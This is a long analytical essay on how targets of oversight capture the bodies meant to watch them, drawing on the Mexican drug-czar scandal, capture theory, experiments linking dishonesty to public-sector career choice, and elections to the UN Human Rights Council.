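# Keeping oversight bodies out of the hands of those they oversee

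## Why people who expect scrutiny want to run the body that applies it

An oversight body is any organisation, office or system whose job is to watch others for wrongdoing and to report or punish it, such as an anti-corruption agency, a court or a financial regulator. An overseer is a person, state or AI system that holds a post in such a body or does its work. A target is a person, firm, state or AI system that the body exists to watch. Staffing these bodies has long been difficult because the people with the most to lose from an honest investigation also have the most to gain from running it. If they or their allies get the job, the likely result is capture, meaning that the body serves its targets' interests instead of the public's.

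In December 1996 President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico put General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo in charge of the national anti-drug agency. Two months later the army detained him on charges of working for Amado Carrillo Fuentes, the head of the Juárez cartel. The defence minister, Enrique Cervantes, announced that the general had taken money and property from the cartel and had protected its cocaine shipments for up to seven years, according to reporting in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by Staff*. *General Jesus Gutierrez Rebollo*, an obituary in The Independent, reports that a court later convicted him of aiding the cartel. The government had founded the agency in 1993 to keep drug operations away from corrupt civilian police, and officials gave much the same reason for choosing a soldier to run it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Fires Drug Czar; Ties to Cartel Alleged*.

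### What a post is worth to a target

The most immediate benefit is advance warning. Thomas Constantine, then head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), told the US Senate in *Mexico and the Southwest Border Initiative* (1997) that the Mexican army had raided the wedding party of Carrillo Fuentes's sister that January, but Carrillo Fuentes escaped because the federal police guarding the party had warned him. Warning matters to respectable firms too. According to *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), a press release from the SEC, the American securities regulator, the accounting firm KPMG altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about coming inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks the work of auditors.

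An overseer can also stop or slow an inquiry. A senior one hardly needs to search for inquiries to stop, because subordinates tell their superiors what they plan to do. Constantine described at least two investigations by joint US-Mexican task forces that failed this way. Officers told their commanders in Mexico City about pending operations, and corrupt commanders leaked them. One of the operations was an attempt to seize sixteen tons of cocaine.

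Running an oversight body also gives access to its files, including the names of informants. The Arellano Félix organisation, a rival cartel based in Tijuana, routinely paid officials for information about potential witnesses, which the head of an anti-drug agency receives as part of the job. Days before his detention, Gutiérrez had been in Washington, where White House, DEA and intelligence officials briefed him. When the news broke, one American official said that if only four people knew a secret, the traffickers would "kill all four people" to be sure of silencing the source. The damage may have been smaller than officials first feared. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy organisation, later concluded that American officials had shared rather little that was really sensitive.

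A target of scrutiny who runs the oversight body can direct it against rivals. As a regional commander in Guadalajara, Gutiérrez made many celebrated arrests, including that of the drug lord Héctor Palma in 1995. According to TNI, the major traffickers he caught belonged to groups that competed with the Juárez cartel. The arrests helped the cartel by removing competitors and by building the record on which Cervantes recommended the general for the national post.

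Some posts give their holders a say over the rules themselves. The clearest examples come from industries that influenced regulators without holding such posts. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, describes how American railroads used state regulation against the trucks that were taking their business. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

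Finally, the office makes its holder look respectable, because people tend to assume that overseers have already been vetted. Barry McCaffrey, the White House drug-policy chief, publicly praised Gutiérrez's "impeccable integrity" about a week before the army detained him. Governments with poor records may want a seat on the UN Human Rights Council partly to gain this respectability.

These benefits matter more to some candidates than to others. Suppose that honest oversight would catch a target with probability *p*, and that the target would lose *L* if caught. If holding the post lowers the probability to *q*, the post is worth (*p* − *q*) × *L* to the target, on top of the salary and prestige that any holder enjoys. This extra value is roughly zero for a candidate with nothing to hide, but it can be much larger than the salary for an exposed candidate, meaning one who would expect honest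 oversight to catch them. The result is a form of adverse selection, in which a post's terms tend to attract the applicants least suited to hold it. Cutting the salary makes this worse, because it drives away honest applicants and leaves the exposed candidate's main reward untouched.

But *q* is not always lower than *p*, because high office also draws attention. Gutiérrez had commanded in Guadalajara for seven years without facing charges. The military inquiry into him began soon after he took over the agency and moved into a Mexico City apartment that he plainly could not afford on his pay. One of Carrillo Fuentes's lieutenants had provided it. Some Mexican analysts doubted that this fully explained the inquiry. Guillermo Garduño, a scholar of the armed forces whom TNI cites, suspected a feud inside the army, a purge of the high command, or a wish to impress Washington before its yearly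 verdict on Mexico's anti-drug efforts. A careful target might do better with a lower, less visible post, or with a friend in the top job.

### Three routes to capture

Infiltration is a form of capture in which a target of oversight, or its secret ally, gets an overseer's post. According to Cervantes, for example, Gutiérrez was already protecting the cartel's shipments years before Zedillo appointed him.

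Conversion happens after appointment, when bribes, job prospects or habit lead an honest overseer to favor those they oversee. The SEC alleged, for instance, that a PCAOB employee sent KPMG confidential information about a planned inspection while looking for a job at the firm.

Takeover is capture from above, in which targets gain control of an oversight body's appointments, budget, cases or legal powers. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, his 2010 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the law professor Nicholas Bagley repeats a joke that industry did not so much capture the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s as receive it as a donation from the Reagan administration. Bagley cautions that the agency was following the known preferences of an elected president, and that capture is hard to tell from politics when those preferences match what industry wants.

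The main concern about who wants an overseer's job is infiltration, but guarding only against that will probably just move the problem, because an organisation that cannot get its own candidate appointed can still influence whoever does get the job. Bribery is the crude method. A subtler one is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the organisations it oversees. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, by De Chiara and Schwarz, models a firm that may prefer offering the prospect of a lucrative future job to making a hidden payment. Everyone can see the firm hiring friendly ex-regulators, so its promise is credible without an explicit deal that an investigator could later find. Influence through habit leaves even less evidence. Regulators depend on the firms they regulate for information, and Bagley notes that some simply come to see the world as the industry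 does.

The routes also reinforce one another. An infiltrator at the top can bring in others, and when Gutiérrez joined the agency, he brought an aide who already faced public accusations of drug ties. Targets who take control can fill every vacancy below them with allies, so they no longer need infiltrators.

This is why a remedy that works well against one route to capture can be useless against another. Selection by lot fills a post by random draw from a list of eligible people. An exposed candidate can then no longer count on getting the job by wanting it more, but the person drawn can still be bribed a week later. Recusal excludes an overseer from a case in which they have a stake. It works only if somebody knows about the stake, so it does little against a secret ally, whose value depends on keeping the stake hidden. A back-check, which independently repeats an overseer's inspection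 to test the overseer, can expose both infiltrators and converts because it examines their work rather than their history, but it fails if the targets control its budget.

### From Juvenal to capture theory

The best-known statement of the problem is a joke about marriage in Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long Roman invective against wives written around the early second century. Juvenal recalls old friends' advice to lock a wife indoors, and asks who will then guard the guards. The wife, he adds, "begins with them". A longer version of the passage survives in one manuscript, though scholars still argue over whether Juvenal wrote it. In that version the guards are rewarded with sex and keep quiet because they share the guilt, which is a plain case of conversion. A few lines earlier, the passage describes a case of infiltration, in which a teacher who paints his eyes and dresses as a woman advises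 the women of the house on marriage and divorce, and turns out to be planning adultery.

Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), contrasts Plato with Juvenal. In Plato's *Republic*, the character Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's question suggests an endless regress in which each layer of guards needs another above it. Hurwicz thought societies can escape the regress and described several ways to do so. Voters can act as the top layer by voting out officials who tolerate corruption. Guards can watch one another in a circle, so that nobody goes unwatched. And some people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to restrain the guards below them.

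A circle of guards works only if they actually watch one another, as Hurwicz stipulated. If one of three guards arrives already in the thief's pay, the guard whom that person should be watching is free to steal. Relying on intervenors has a more basic problem. Hurwicz remarked that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among such people, which is surely right, but a society can choose only from those who come forward or accept. His formal scheme also fits infiltration poorly. It divides each player's moves into legal and illegal ones, and enforcement succeeds when the legal moves are more attractive, but applying for a post is legal even when the applicant intends to do harm with it.

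Stigler had argued more bluntly that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. To test this, he compared truck weight limits across the American states. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that organised interests shape rules, but it falls well short of showing that industries generally control their regulators.

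Stigler's article became the founding text of capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Later scholars have narrowed the thesis considerably. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket treats his most famous line as the prime example of overclaiming. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a volume on preventing capture, find no compelling evidence left for the older, more extreme diagnoses and say that capture varies in degree and kind. Bagley told the Senate that some agencies give way to industry pressure but most resist it.

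Most of this work concerns what happens to overseers once they are in office. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a survey of the field, lists lobbying, coercion, revolving doors and influence over committees in its abstract, along with some evidence on how the way regulators are selected affects their decisions. Stigler's remedy also applies to overseers in office. He saw no use in preaching to commissioners or to those who appoint them, and wanted to reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the industry.

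That advice makes sense against conversion, but it is much less effective against someone who took the job to avoid prison, because that person's reward never came from the employer. Nor would anyone notice a change in an infiltrator's conduct in office, since the loyalty was there from the first day. An account of the problem therefore has to start earlier, with who wants the office and why.

Wanting to run an oversight body is only weak evidence of guilt. A prosecutor may want to run an anti-corruption agency because she hates corruption, and an auditor may want to inspect other auditors because he knows where firms hide their losses. Others are simply ambitious, and their ambition can serve the public well. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials who wanted higher posts set up a sting and had the members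 arrested, which helped the officials' careers. Experiments on whether dishonest people are more drawn to public posts have had different results in different countries. Bagley warns that capture is easy to allege and hard to disprove. An accusation about someone's secret motives is even harder to answer, so a person who expects scrutiny could use one to keep a zealous candidate out.

Evidence that a candidate has ties to the people he would oversee is far more useful than evidence that he wants the job. The Los Angeles Times editorial *An 'Honest' General Takes a Fall* observed that Gutiérrez's arrests had not seriously hurt the Juárez cartel, and that somebody could have noticed this before his appointment. *Newsweek* reported that a DEA database already listed him as a suspect, with a note about questionable relations with traffickers. Checking either would not have required guessing why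 he wanted the job. He may not even have asked for it, since the Los Angeles Times reported that Zedillo had handpicked him.

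## Estimating who will seek the post

Most appointing bodies choose overseers from people who have applied or indicated that they would accept. Before advertising a post, they would benefit from knowing how many applicants will be exposed candidates. Nobody can count these candidates, because they hide what makes them exposed. But a simple model shows which quantities matter, and experiments on who wants public jobs give some idea of how large they might be.

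### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose people apply for a post when its pay, status and protection together outweigh the drawbacks of taking it, including giving up another job. Protection is worth (*p* − *q*) × *L*, as before, but it is easier to estimate as the chance of being caught, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the post removes.

If honest oversight would catch someone with probability 0.4, they would then lose $500,000 in earnings, fines and legal costs, and holding the post would halve their risk of being caught, the protection is worth 0.4 × $500,000 × 0.5 = $100,000 to them. If the pay and status of the post are worth $20,000 less than the alternative, a candidate with nothing to hide won't apply, but this person will, because they still come out $80,000 ahead.

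Suppose that 1,000 people are eligible and 50 of them are exposed. The post is unattractive, so only 2% of the other 950 apply (19 people), while 30% of the exposed apply (15 people). Exposed people are 5% of those eligible but 44% of the applicants. Suppose the appointing body's screening then rejects 60% of the exposed applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. Six exposed candidates and about 17 others remain, so about 26% of the shortlist is still exposed.

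The sum is easier to adapt in the form of odds, meaning the number of exposed people for each ordinary one:

odds on the shortlist = odds among the eligible × ratio of application rates × ratio of pass rates

Here the odds are 50/950 × 30/2 × 40/90, or about 0.35, which is equivalent to the earlier 26%. The application ratio of 15 raises the odds most. To cancel it, the screening would have to pass exposed applicants at one-fifteenth the rate of ordinary ones. If it still passed 90% of ordinary applicants, it would need to catch 94% of exposed ones, which would be difficult because they are hiding what they did.

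The ratio depends on ordinary candidates as much as on exposed ones. If a scandal at the oversight body halved the share of ordinary people who apply, from 2% to 1%, exposed candidates would make up 61% of applicants even if no more of them applied.

The model leaves out a good deal. The example assumes that only 30% of exposed people apply, because some will fear the publicity that comes with office, some already have a friend in the post, and many will never think of applying. The 30% and the 2% are both guesses, so the 44% is no more reliable than they are.

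Hanna and Wang (2013), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, start from a similar condition for government jobs in India. In their version, a person wants such a job if *k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*), where *k* is the government wage and *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in the private sector. The function *g* is whatever else the person gets from the job, and it increases with public spirit (*P*) and willingness to cheat (*C*).

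Able people have better private offers, so an able person who still prefers the government job must be getting more from it in some other way, through public spirit or graft. A distinguished lawyer who takes a large pay cut to run an anti-corruption agency, for example, may be unusually public-spirited or unusually in need of protection, and nobody can tell which from the pay cut alone.

### Cheating at dice and wanting a government job

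Most of the experiments in this field use a game in which players can gain by cheating and nobody can prove that a particular person cheated, although heavy cheating shows up in the totals. Researchers use these games because they can't learn much by asking students whether they would take bribes.

Hanna and Wang recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and earned half a rupee per point. An honest student would score 147 on average and reach 173 only about one time in a hundred, yet 34% of students reported at least 173.

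The students who reported more points were more likely to want a government job. Those above the median were 6.3% more likely to want one than those below it, though this difference was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The full score gave stronger evidence, with an increase of one standard deviation going with a 4.2% higher probability of preferring government work, significant at the 1% level. Students who kept more of a 50-rupee gift rather than giving it to charity also tended to prefer government work.

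To test whether cheating at dice for small change predicts corruption in office, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses in the surrounding state of Karnataka. Surveyors had already made unannounced visits to the nurses' health centres over about two years, recording who was missing. Nurses with dice scores above the median were about 7% more likely to be absent while drawing their pay. As a check, Hanna and Wang compared each nurse's score with the attendance of the doctor at the same centre and found no relation.

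This is useful but not strong support for the dice task. The researchers had to pay the nurses in sweets because they could not give government workers cash, and the difference between high and low scorers is statistically significant only with controls for the nurses' backgrounds and the design of the wider attendance study.

More direct measures were worse predictors. Hanna and Wang also had students play a game in which they could lie to another student for money, but lying in the game did not predict who wanted a government job. Questions about bribery were not consistent predictors either. Students who thought that doing business in India required bribes were slightly less keen on government work, and nurses who thought most businesses paid bribes had better attendance. An appointing body will probably learn little by asking candidates how they feel about corruption.

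Cheating predicted job preferences about equally well among students of high and low ability, so screening applicants with a difficult entrance exam would have left the pool about as honest as before.

Banerjee, Baul and Rosenblat (2015), in *On Self Selection of the Corrupt into the Public Sector*, used a task closer to an overseer's work. They compared 41 people in Delhi preparing for India's civil-service examination with 33 business students heading for private firms. Each acted as a supervisor, marking another participant's answers to number puzzles and collecting tokens from a counter to pay that worker. Supervisors could claim too many tokens, pay the worker too few, or do both, and they kept the difference.

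The civil-service group took an average of 7.56 tokens each, worth 50 rupees apiece, while the business students took 3.27. False claims at the counter, which represented public money, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gap. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they took from the workers, or in the share who took anything (70% against 63%). So Banerjee and colleagues found that the aspiring officials who cheated took more, but not that clearly more of them cheated. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 74 supervisors and the two groups differed sharply in caste and family income, although the gap remained after statistical adjustment for those differences.

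### Would-be judges and prosecutors in Ukraine

The closest test concerns people who want to enforce the law. In *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, Gans-Morse (2021) studied 576 students at an elite Ukrainian legal academy in the autumn of 2017. The students rated from one to seven how likely they would be to choose each of eight legal careers if they could take any job. Five of the careers were public (judge, prosecutor, investigator, bailiff and government lawyer) and three were private.

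To measure dishonesty, Gans-Morse asked students to think of a number from one to six, look at a die roll on the screen, and then report what number they had thought of. A correct guess earned more than a wrong one. Over 40 rounds an honest student would guess right about 6.7 times. If a student lies in a fraction θ of the rounds, the expected share of correct guesses rises to 1/6 + (5/6)θ. Turning this round gives an estimate of how often someone cheats:

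estimated cheat rate = (6/5) × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6)

The average student claimed 19.3 correct guesses, which gives a cheat rate of 38%. In a second game, students playing citizens could offer a bribe for a permit, and students playing bureaucrats could accept one. Every completed bribe cost two other participants money. Overall, 27% of students offered or accepted a bribe. In a third game, students divided a sum between themselves and a charity, giving the charity 62% on average.

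Across the three games, students with a one-standard-deviation stronger preference for a public legal career (1.2 points on the seven-point scale) had a cheat rate 5.9 percentage points higher, were 5.8 points more likely to bribe, and gave a share to charity that was 5.4 points lower. Preference for a private legal career was unrelated to any of these measures. Adjusting for grades, attitudes to risk, sex, department and relatives in the legal system changed these results little.

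Among the same students, however, those who wanted public careers scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about their own commitment to public service. Gans-Morse suggests that some of them may sincerely think of themselves as public-minded. If so, an interviewer who looks for signs of lying would miss them.

However, the wish for a public legal career accounted for less than 4% of the variation in cheating, so many would-be prosecutors were honest and many would-be commercial lawyers cheated. The index also mixes overseers' posts with jobs such as bailiff. The study covered only one academy, though its graduates make up about 10% of the district judges in Kyiv and in the academy's own city.

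The result is more discouraging because Ukraine had already begun a large anti-corruption campaign after its 2014 revolution, with a new national agency, public income declarations for officials and new bodies to select and discipline judges. Gans-Morse thought the campaign might have drawn idealists towards the courts. If it did, there were too few of them three years later to reverse the pattern.

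### The opposite result in Denmark

For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) ran the 40-round guessing game with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these fields fill most administrative posts in the Danish state. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

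The difference came mainly from the most honest students. Of those who practically never cheated, 53% preferred a public career, compared with about 35% of those who cheated at least half the time.

Students who cheated more also gave less to charity and cared more about wages, and those who cared more about wages were less interested in public administration. These two traits accounted for about 30% of the difference in cheating. The dishonest students were particularly keen on finance, which was by far the best-paid option. Barfort and colleagues later obtained job records for the 155 participants who had graduated and found work. The students' early career wishes predicted their actual jobs well. The link between cheating and actual jobs was about the same size, but the group was too small to confirm it.

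Danish students cheated about as much as Ukrainian ones, 42% of the time on average against 38%. Gans-Morse warns against reading much into such comparisons, since the Ukrainian sample contained only law students, but there is no sign here that Denmark has a more honest supply of graduates. The two countries differ in where their honest students want to work.

In Indonesia, Alatas and others found no relation between students' interest in public jobs and their willingness to bribe in a game, possibly because the sample was small. In Russia, Gans-Morse and others repeated much of the Ukrainian design with students considering the public sector in general. The more dishonest students seemed to avoid public jobs, as in Denmark.

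### What people expect to get away with

The findings from Denmark and India can both be right if who seeks a post depends on what people expect to get away with in it. Where officials rarely face punishment, a government job offers a dishonest person an illegal income on top of the salary. That extra income disappears when punishment is likely, and the job then appeals mostly to people who want it for other reasons. Economists have built models in which either situation sustains itself, because corrupt officials protect one another and attract more people like themselves, while honest officials make corruption risky and so deter corrupt applicants.

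Ukrainian students had plenty of evidence that corrupt officials went unpunished. In a 2015 poll, 66% of Ukrainians called the courts very corrupt. Officials earned less than private employees on paper, but Gorodnichenko and Peter, cited by Gans-Morse, found that the two groups spent similar amounts and owned similar assets, so the officials presumably had other income. Journalists regularly reported on judges whose cars cost several times their yearly salary.

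The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between countries does not establish it. Transparency International, which ranks countries from least to most corrupt, placed Denmark 2nd in 2017, India 81st, Ukraine 130th and Russia 135th. If perceived corruption alone decided who wanted public jobs, the results for Russia should resemble those for Ukraine. Gans-Morse suggests that the strength of the state, its geopolitical aims and the chances of getting rich in private business may also matter. Dishonest Russians might have had better options elsewhere. Barfort and colleagues say they could not test the role of perceived corruption or monitoring, because all their students faced the same Danish conditions.

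Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Selection into Corruption*, dealt with this problem by creating an opportunity for graft. They recruited 398 students at a private university in Bogotá, measured their honesty with 40 private die rolls, and then had each student choose between two jobs. One paid a fixed fee for adding up numbers, plus a bonus for each correct sum. The other paid a fixed fee for dividing 14,000 pesos (about $4.50) among five charities, using sealed envelopes and in complete privacy.

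In some sessions, the charity money was toy banknotes, which the researchers would later convert into real donations. In others, it was real cash, which a student could secretly pocket. The job was otherwise the same, and the instructions never mentioned stealing. The researchers assigned the two versions to sessions at random, so any difference in who chose the charity job, beyond chance variation, must be due to the real cash.

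With toy money, roughly 32% of students chose the charity job. Real cash lowered that share by about 10 percentage points overall. The share rose by 6.3 points among students whose dice scores were so high that honest rolling would almost never produce them, and fell by 17 points among everyone else.

Most of the change came from honest students leaving. Brassiolo and colleagues think these students cared about their reputation or felt uncomfortable taking part in something corruptible. A reputation for corruption may therefore harm an oversight body more by putting off good applicants than by attracting bad ones.

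The experiment also gives a rough idea of the application ratio. If 32% of each group had chosen the job before the cash, about 38% of the heavy cheaters and 15% of the others would have chosen it afterward, a ratio of about 2.5. With that ratio instead of 15, exposed candidates in the invented example would make up about 12% of applicants, not 44%. The Danish figures (35% against 53%) give a ratio of about 0.66, which would reduce exposed candidates to about 3% of applicants, a smaller share than in the eligible population. These ratios describe people who cheat at dice, not people with something to hide, so they cannot replace the real number. But they show that 15 is a pessimistic assumption and that the ratio can fall below one under good conditions.

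Brassiolo and colleagues then asked how much of the stealing came from the kind of people who chose the job and how much from temptation. Of the students who knowingly chose the job with real cash, about 70% kept some of it, and together they took about 45% of the charities' money. In other sessions, students chose the job expecting toy notes and learned only afterwards that the notes would be real. Only 9.5% of them failed to hand over the full amount, hardly more than the 4.8% who did so when the notes were toys.

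Nearly all of the theft was due to who had chosen the job, but I would not expect the pattern to be as clear outside a laboratory.

By a rough calculation, only about forty students were in the group that received the cash unexpectedly. They had a few minutes to get used to the idea, and an experimenter had just announced the change to the whole room. An official has years to notice opportunities and to watch colleagues take them. Careful selection can reduce the risk of conversion, but it would be rash to rely on it alone.

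### Whether higher pay helps

In the invented example, raising the pay by $30,000 improves the applicant pool. The exposed candidate already comes out $80,000 ahead by taking the post, so the raise hardly affects the decision to apply. The ordinary candidate goes from $20,000 behind to $10,000 ahead. If the raise lifts applications from 2% to 6% among ordinary people and from 30% to 32% among the exposed, there are 57 ordinary applicants and 16 exposed ones, and the exposed share falls from 44% to about 22%.

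A study of Danish students by Barfort and colleagues seems to point the other way, because higher public pay led more of the dishonest ones to choose a public job. The students chose between their favourite public job and their favourite private one at nine imaginary pairs of salaries. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more (about $3,300), the students who still chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, against 43% for the rest. At the existing pay gap of about 5,000 kroner, the difference shrank to 9 points. It reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more.

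These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers warn against concluding that corrupt countries should cut salaries. Higher pay gives officials more to lose if they are dismissed, and in poor countries it may keep them from needing bribes to live on. Evidence from Mexico is also more favourable to higher pay. Hanna and Wang cite an experiment there by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in which higher wages for public jobs attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence and personality tests and reported no less public spirit.

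A higher salary attracts people who want money, as the Danish cheats did, but an exposed candidate wants protection and will accept a poor salary to get it. Raising an overseer's pay should therefore make infiltrators a smaller share of the applicants, though it may also bring in people whom a target could later bribe. For most oversight bodies, the first effect probably matters more as long as the post pays clearly less than comparable work. In Denmark, public pay had to rise well above private pay before the public pool became the less honest one, so closing a pay gap seems unlikely to do much harm.

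### How hard candidates try to get in

So far we have assumed that people only choose whether to apply. In practice people also campaign for important posts, and an exposed candidate has reason to campaign harder. In the invented example, an exposed candidate would spend up to $80,000 to get the post, and an ordinary candidate would spend nothing.

Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2016), in *Who Runs?*, studied this kind of contest using laboratory elections at the University of Konstanz. Each group had three voters and four politicians, two in each of two parties. The politicians first invested points to become their party's candidate. If the two rivals in a party invested *I*₁ and *I*₂, the first won the nomination with probability *I*₁/(*I*₁ + *I*₂). The two nominees then promised to hand over part of a 270-point budget to the voters. The election winner received 50 points for holding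 office and was free to break the promise.

The researchers assumed that people differ in how much they dislike lying. In their model, promising *P* points and handing over *T* reduces the value of winning by (β/2) × (*P* − *T*)²/*P*, where a larger β means a stronger dislike of lying. A politician with β above 1 does best by handing over *P* × (1 − 1/β), and one with a lower β hands over nothing. If two politicians both promise the full 270 points, winning is worth 320 points to one who doesn't mind lying (β = 0). One with β = 2 gives away 135 points and loses another 67.5 for breaking the promise, so winning is worth only 117.5. The less honest politician should therefore invest more in the nomination.

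This happened when voters could not see the investments. For each extra point that politicians invested, they fell about 0.75 points further short of their promises and gave voters about 0.63 points less. Because bigger investors won more nominations, voters could expect 10.43 points less (about 9% of the average transfer) from the nominees than from the politicians they had beaten. The pattern remained when the cost of the investment was cancelled, as it was in about half of the rounds, which suggests that politicians were not simply trying to recover their costs.

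In other sessions, voters saw how much each nominee had invested. They treated heavy investment as a bad sign, and investing an extra 10 points lowered a candidate's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. The loss from adverse selection dropped to 0.59 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The published version, *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2020), is more cautious. It keeps the 9% result for hidden investments but notes that some differences between hidden and visible investments were not statistically significant. The harm from hidden competition is therefore better established than the benefit of openness.

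Even so, making campaigns for oversight posts visible seems worthwhile, because it takes little effort. An appointing body could require candidates to disclose whom they lobbied, who lobbied for them and who paid for it. The body would then have more evidence to judge them by than their eagerness. The voters in Konstanz had a clearer reason to distrust eagerness than an appointing body would, since politicians there could gain only money by winning.

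### From dishonesty to exposure

All of these experiments measure dishonesty, and most compare it with the careers that students say they want. None directly measures whether people who expect an investigation seek the investigator's post. The difference matters because someone who expects an investigation need not be generally dishonest. A person who took one large bribe ten years ago might report every die roll truthfully and still badly want to control the file on that bribe. A student who lies about dice for a few dollars has no investigation to fear, so the post would not offer any protection the student needs.

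This makes it hard to say whether the experiments understate or overstate the problem. They may understate it because their stakes were tiny. A student in Bogotá could steal at most $4.50, while a corrupt official may face prison. They may overstate it because a student can want to be a judge without attracting attention and has little past to examine, while a real candidate for high office invites scrutiny of their past from journalists and rivals.

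Elected offices that carry immunity from prosecution allow a clearer test of whether people seek office for protection. If they do, people already under investigation should stand more often for offices that carry immunity, and less often after a country removes it. This would not settle the question for oversight bodies, because immunity protects its holder openly and by law, whereas an infiltrator gets protection by controlling cases and files and has to hide the reason for wanting the post.

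Another approach would be to compare later convictions among everyone who applied to an oversight body, including those it rejected, with convictions among similar people who never applied. But applicants who got in may have used the post to avoid conviction, so the comparison would count the most successful infiltrators as innocent. Financial records are harder to alter afterwards. Where officials must declare their income and property, as in Ukraine since its reforms, an independent auditor could check the declarations that a random sample of eligible officials filed before a vacancy opened, and then see whether those with unexplained wealth were more likely to apply.

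## Deciding which states may sit: the UN Human Rights Council

One way to keep exposed candidates out is to bar anyone with a bad record from the post. The United Nations has tried this with its main human rights body since 2006. States suit such a test because a repressive government can hardly hide its repression. Researchers score every country's human rights record each year, so they can count the exposed candidates, see which ones win and check how the winners vote.

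### Seats as shields

The Human Rights Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, ran from 1946 to 2006 and had 53 member states by the end. Regional groups nominated the members and the UN's Economic and Social Council elected them. Candidates did not have to meet any outside standard, or even cooperate with the Commission's own inspectors, according to *Sins of Commission* (Sachs, 2003), a student research project at Oxford.

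The Commission could not punish anyone directly, but it could send investigators or condemn a government by resolution. The political scientists James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found in *The Cost of Shame* (2009) that condemned countries later received less money from the World Bank and other multilateral lenders, though aid from individual governments hardly changed.

A seat gave a government a vote on these decisions and other members to trade favours with. Uganda was a member in March 1977, when the Commission shelved a proposal to investigate it. By some estimates, Idi Amin's regime had killed about 100,000 people there. Iraq held a seat during the Anfal campaign of 1987–88, when its forces attacked Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons, and later won another term. In 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, wrote that states had sought membership "to protect themselves against criticism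 or to criticize others".

The figures support Annan for the Commission's last years but not for its whole history. Sachs compared members with non-members using the yearly ratings of Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group. Members had better ratings for most of the period from 1972, but the pattern reversed around 1999. Between 2000 and 2002, 45.2% of the world's most repressive regimes had a seat in the following year, compared with 26.6% of all countries, and the gap remained after Sachs adjusted for the number of seats each region held. The most repressive regimes were about 1.7 times as likely as the average country to sit on the Commission, which is clear adverse selection but far from a takeover.

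In *The Politics of Shame* (2006), Lebovic and Voeten examined whether a seat on the Commission protected the country that held it. They studied which countries the Commission singled out between 1977 and 2001, and how severely it treated them. During the Cold War, a country's treatment depended partly on its allies, its power and whether it was a member of the Commission. Afterwards these mattered less, and its actual abuses, treaty commitments and part in cooperative work such as peacekeeping mattered more.

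Repressive governments took more seats just as seats were losing their power to protect. Many of these governments probably had more reason to expect scrutiny once superpower patrons stopped protecting them, so even a seat that offered less protection could be worth having. The averages may also understate how much seats protected. If the governments that expect scrutiny are the ones that seek seats, a seat that only lowered their risk to the normal level would appear to have no effect.

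### The rules of 2006

The General Assembly replaced the Commission with the Human Rights Council in 2006. The Council has 47 seats: 13 each for Africa and Asia-Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven for Western European and other states, and six for Eastern Europe. All UN members vote on each candidate separately, by secret ballot. Terms last three years, and after two in a row a state must step down for at least a year.

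For the first time, members must also "uphold the highest standards" of human rights and cooperate fully with the Council. States voting in the election must consider each candidate's contributions to human rights and its voluntary pledges. Human Rights Watch (2006) observed that this may sound obvious, but that nobody had written it down before. The Council also reviews the record of every UN member in turn, and reviews its own members during their terms, so states can no longer escape all examination by winning a seat. If two-thirds of the states voting agree, the General Assembly can suspend a member for gross and systematic human rights violations.

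Annan wanted a two-thirds majority for elections as well, hoping that the worst abusers would never reach it. The Assembly settled for an absolute majority of all members, which was 96 votes in 2006, as Scoop's *Will Human Rights Council Have Better Membership?* explains. It is now 97.

A duty to consider something is hard to enforce when the ballot is secret. The Universal Rights Group's *Human Rights Council elections* concludes that from 2006 to 2015 governments largely forgot or ignored the new standards and voted according to their diplomatic relations with the candidates. But the more serious weakness was in the nominations.

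### One candidate for each seat

On 13 October 2026 the General Assembly filled 15 seats on the Human Rights Council. For the second year running, every regional group had put forward exactly as many states as it had seats to fill. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, calls the election a mockery in *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

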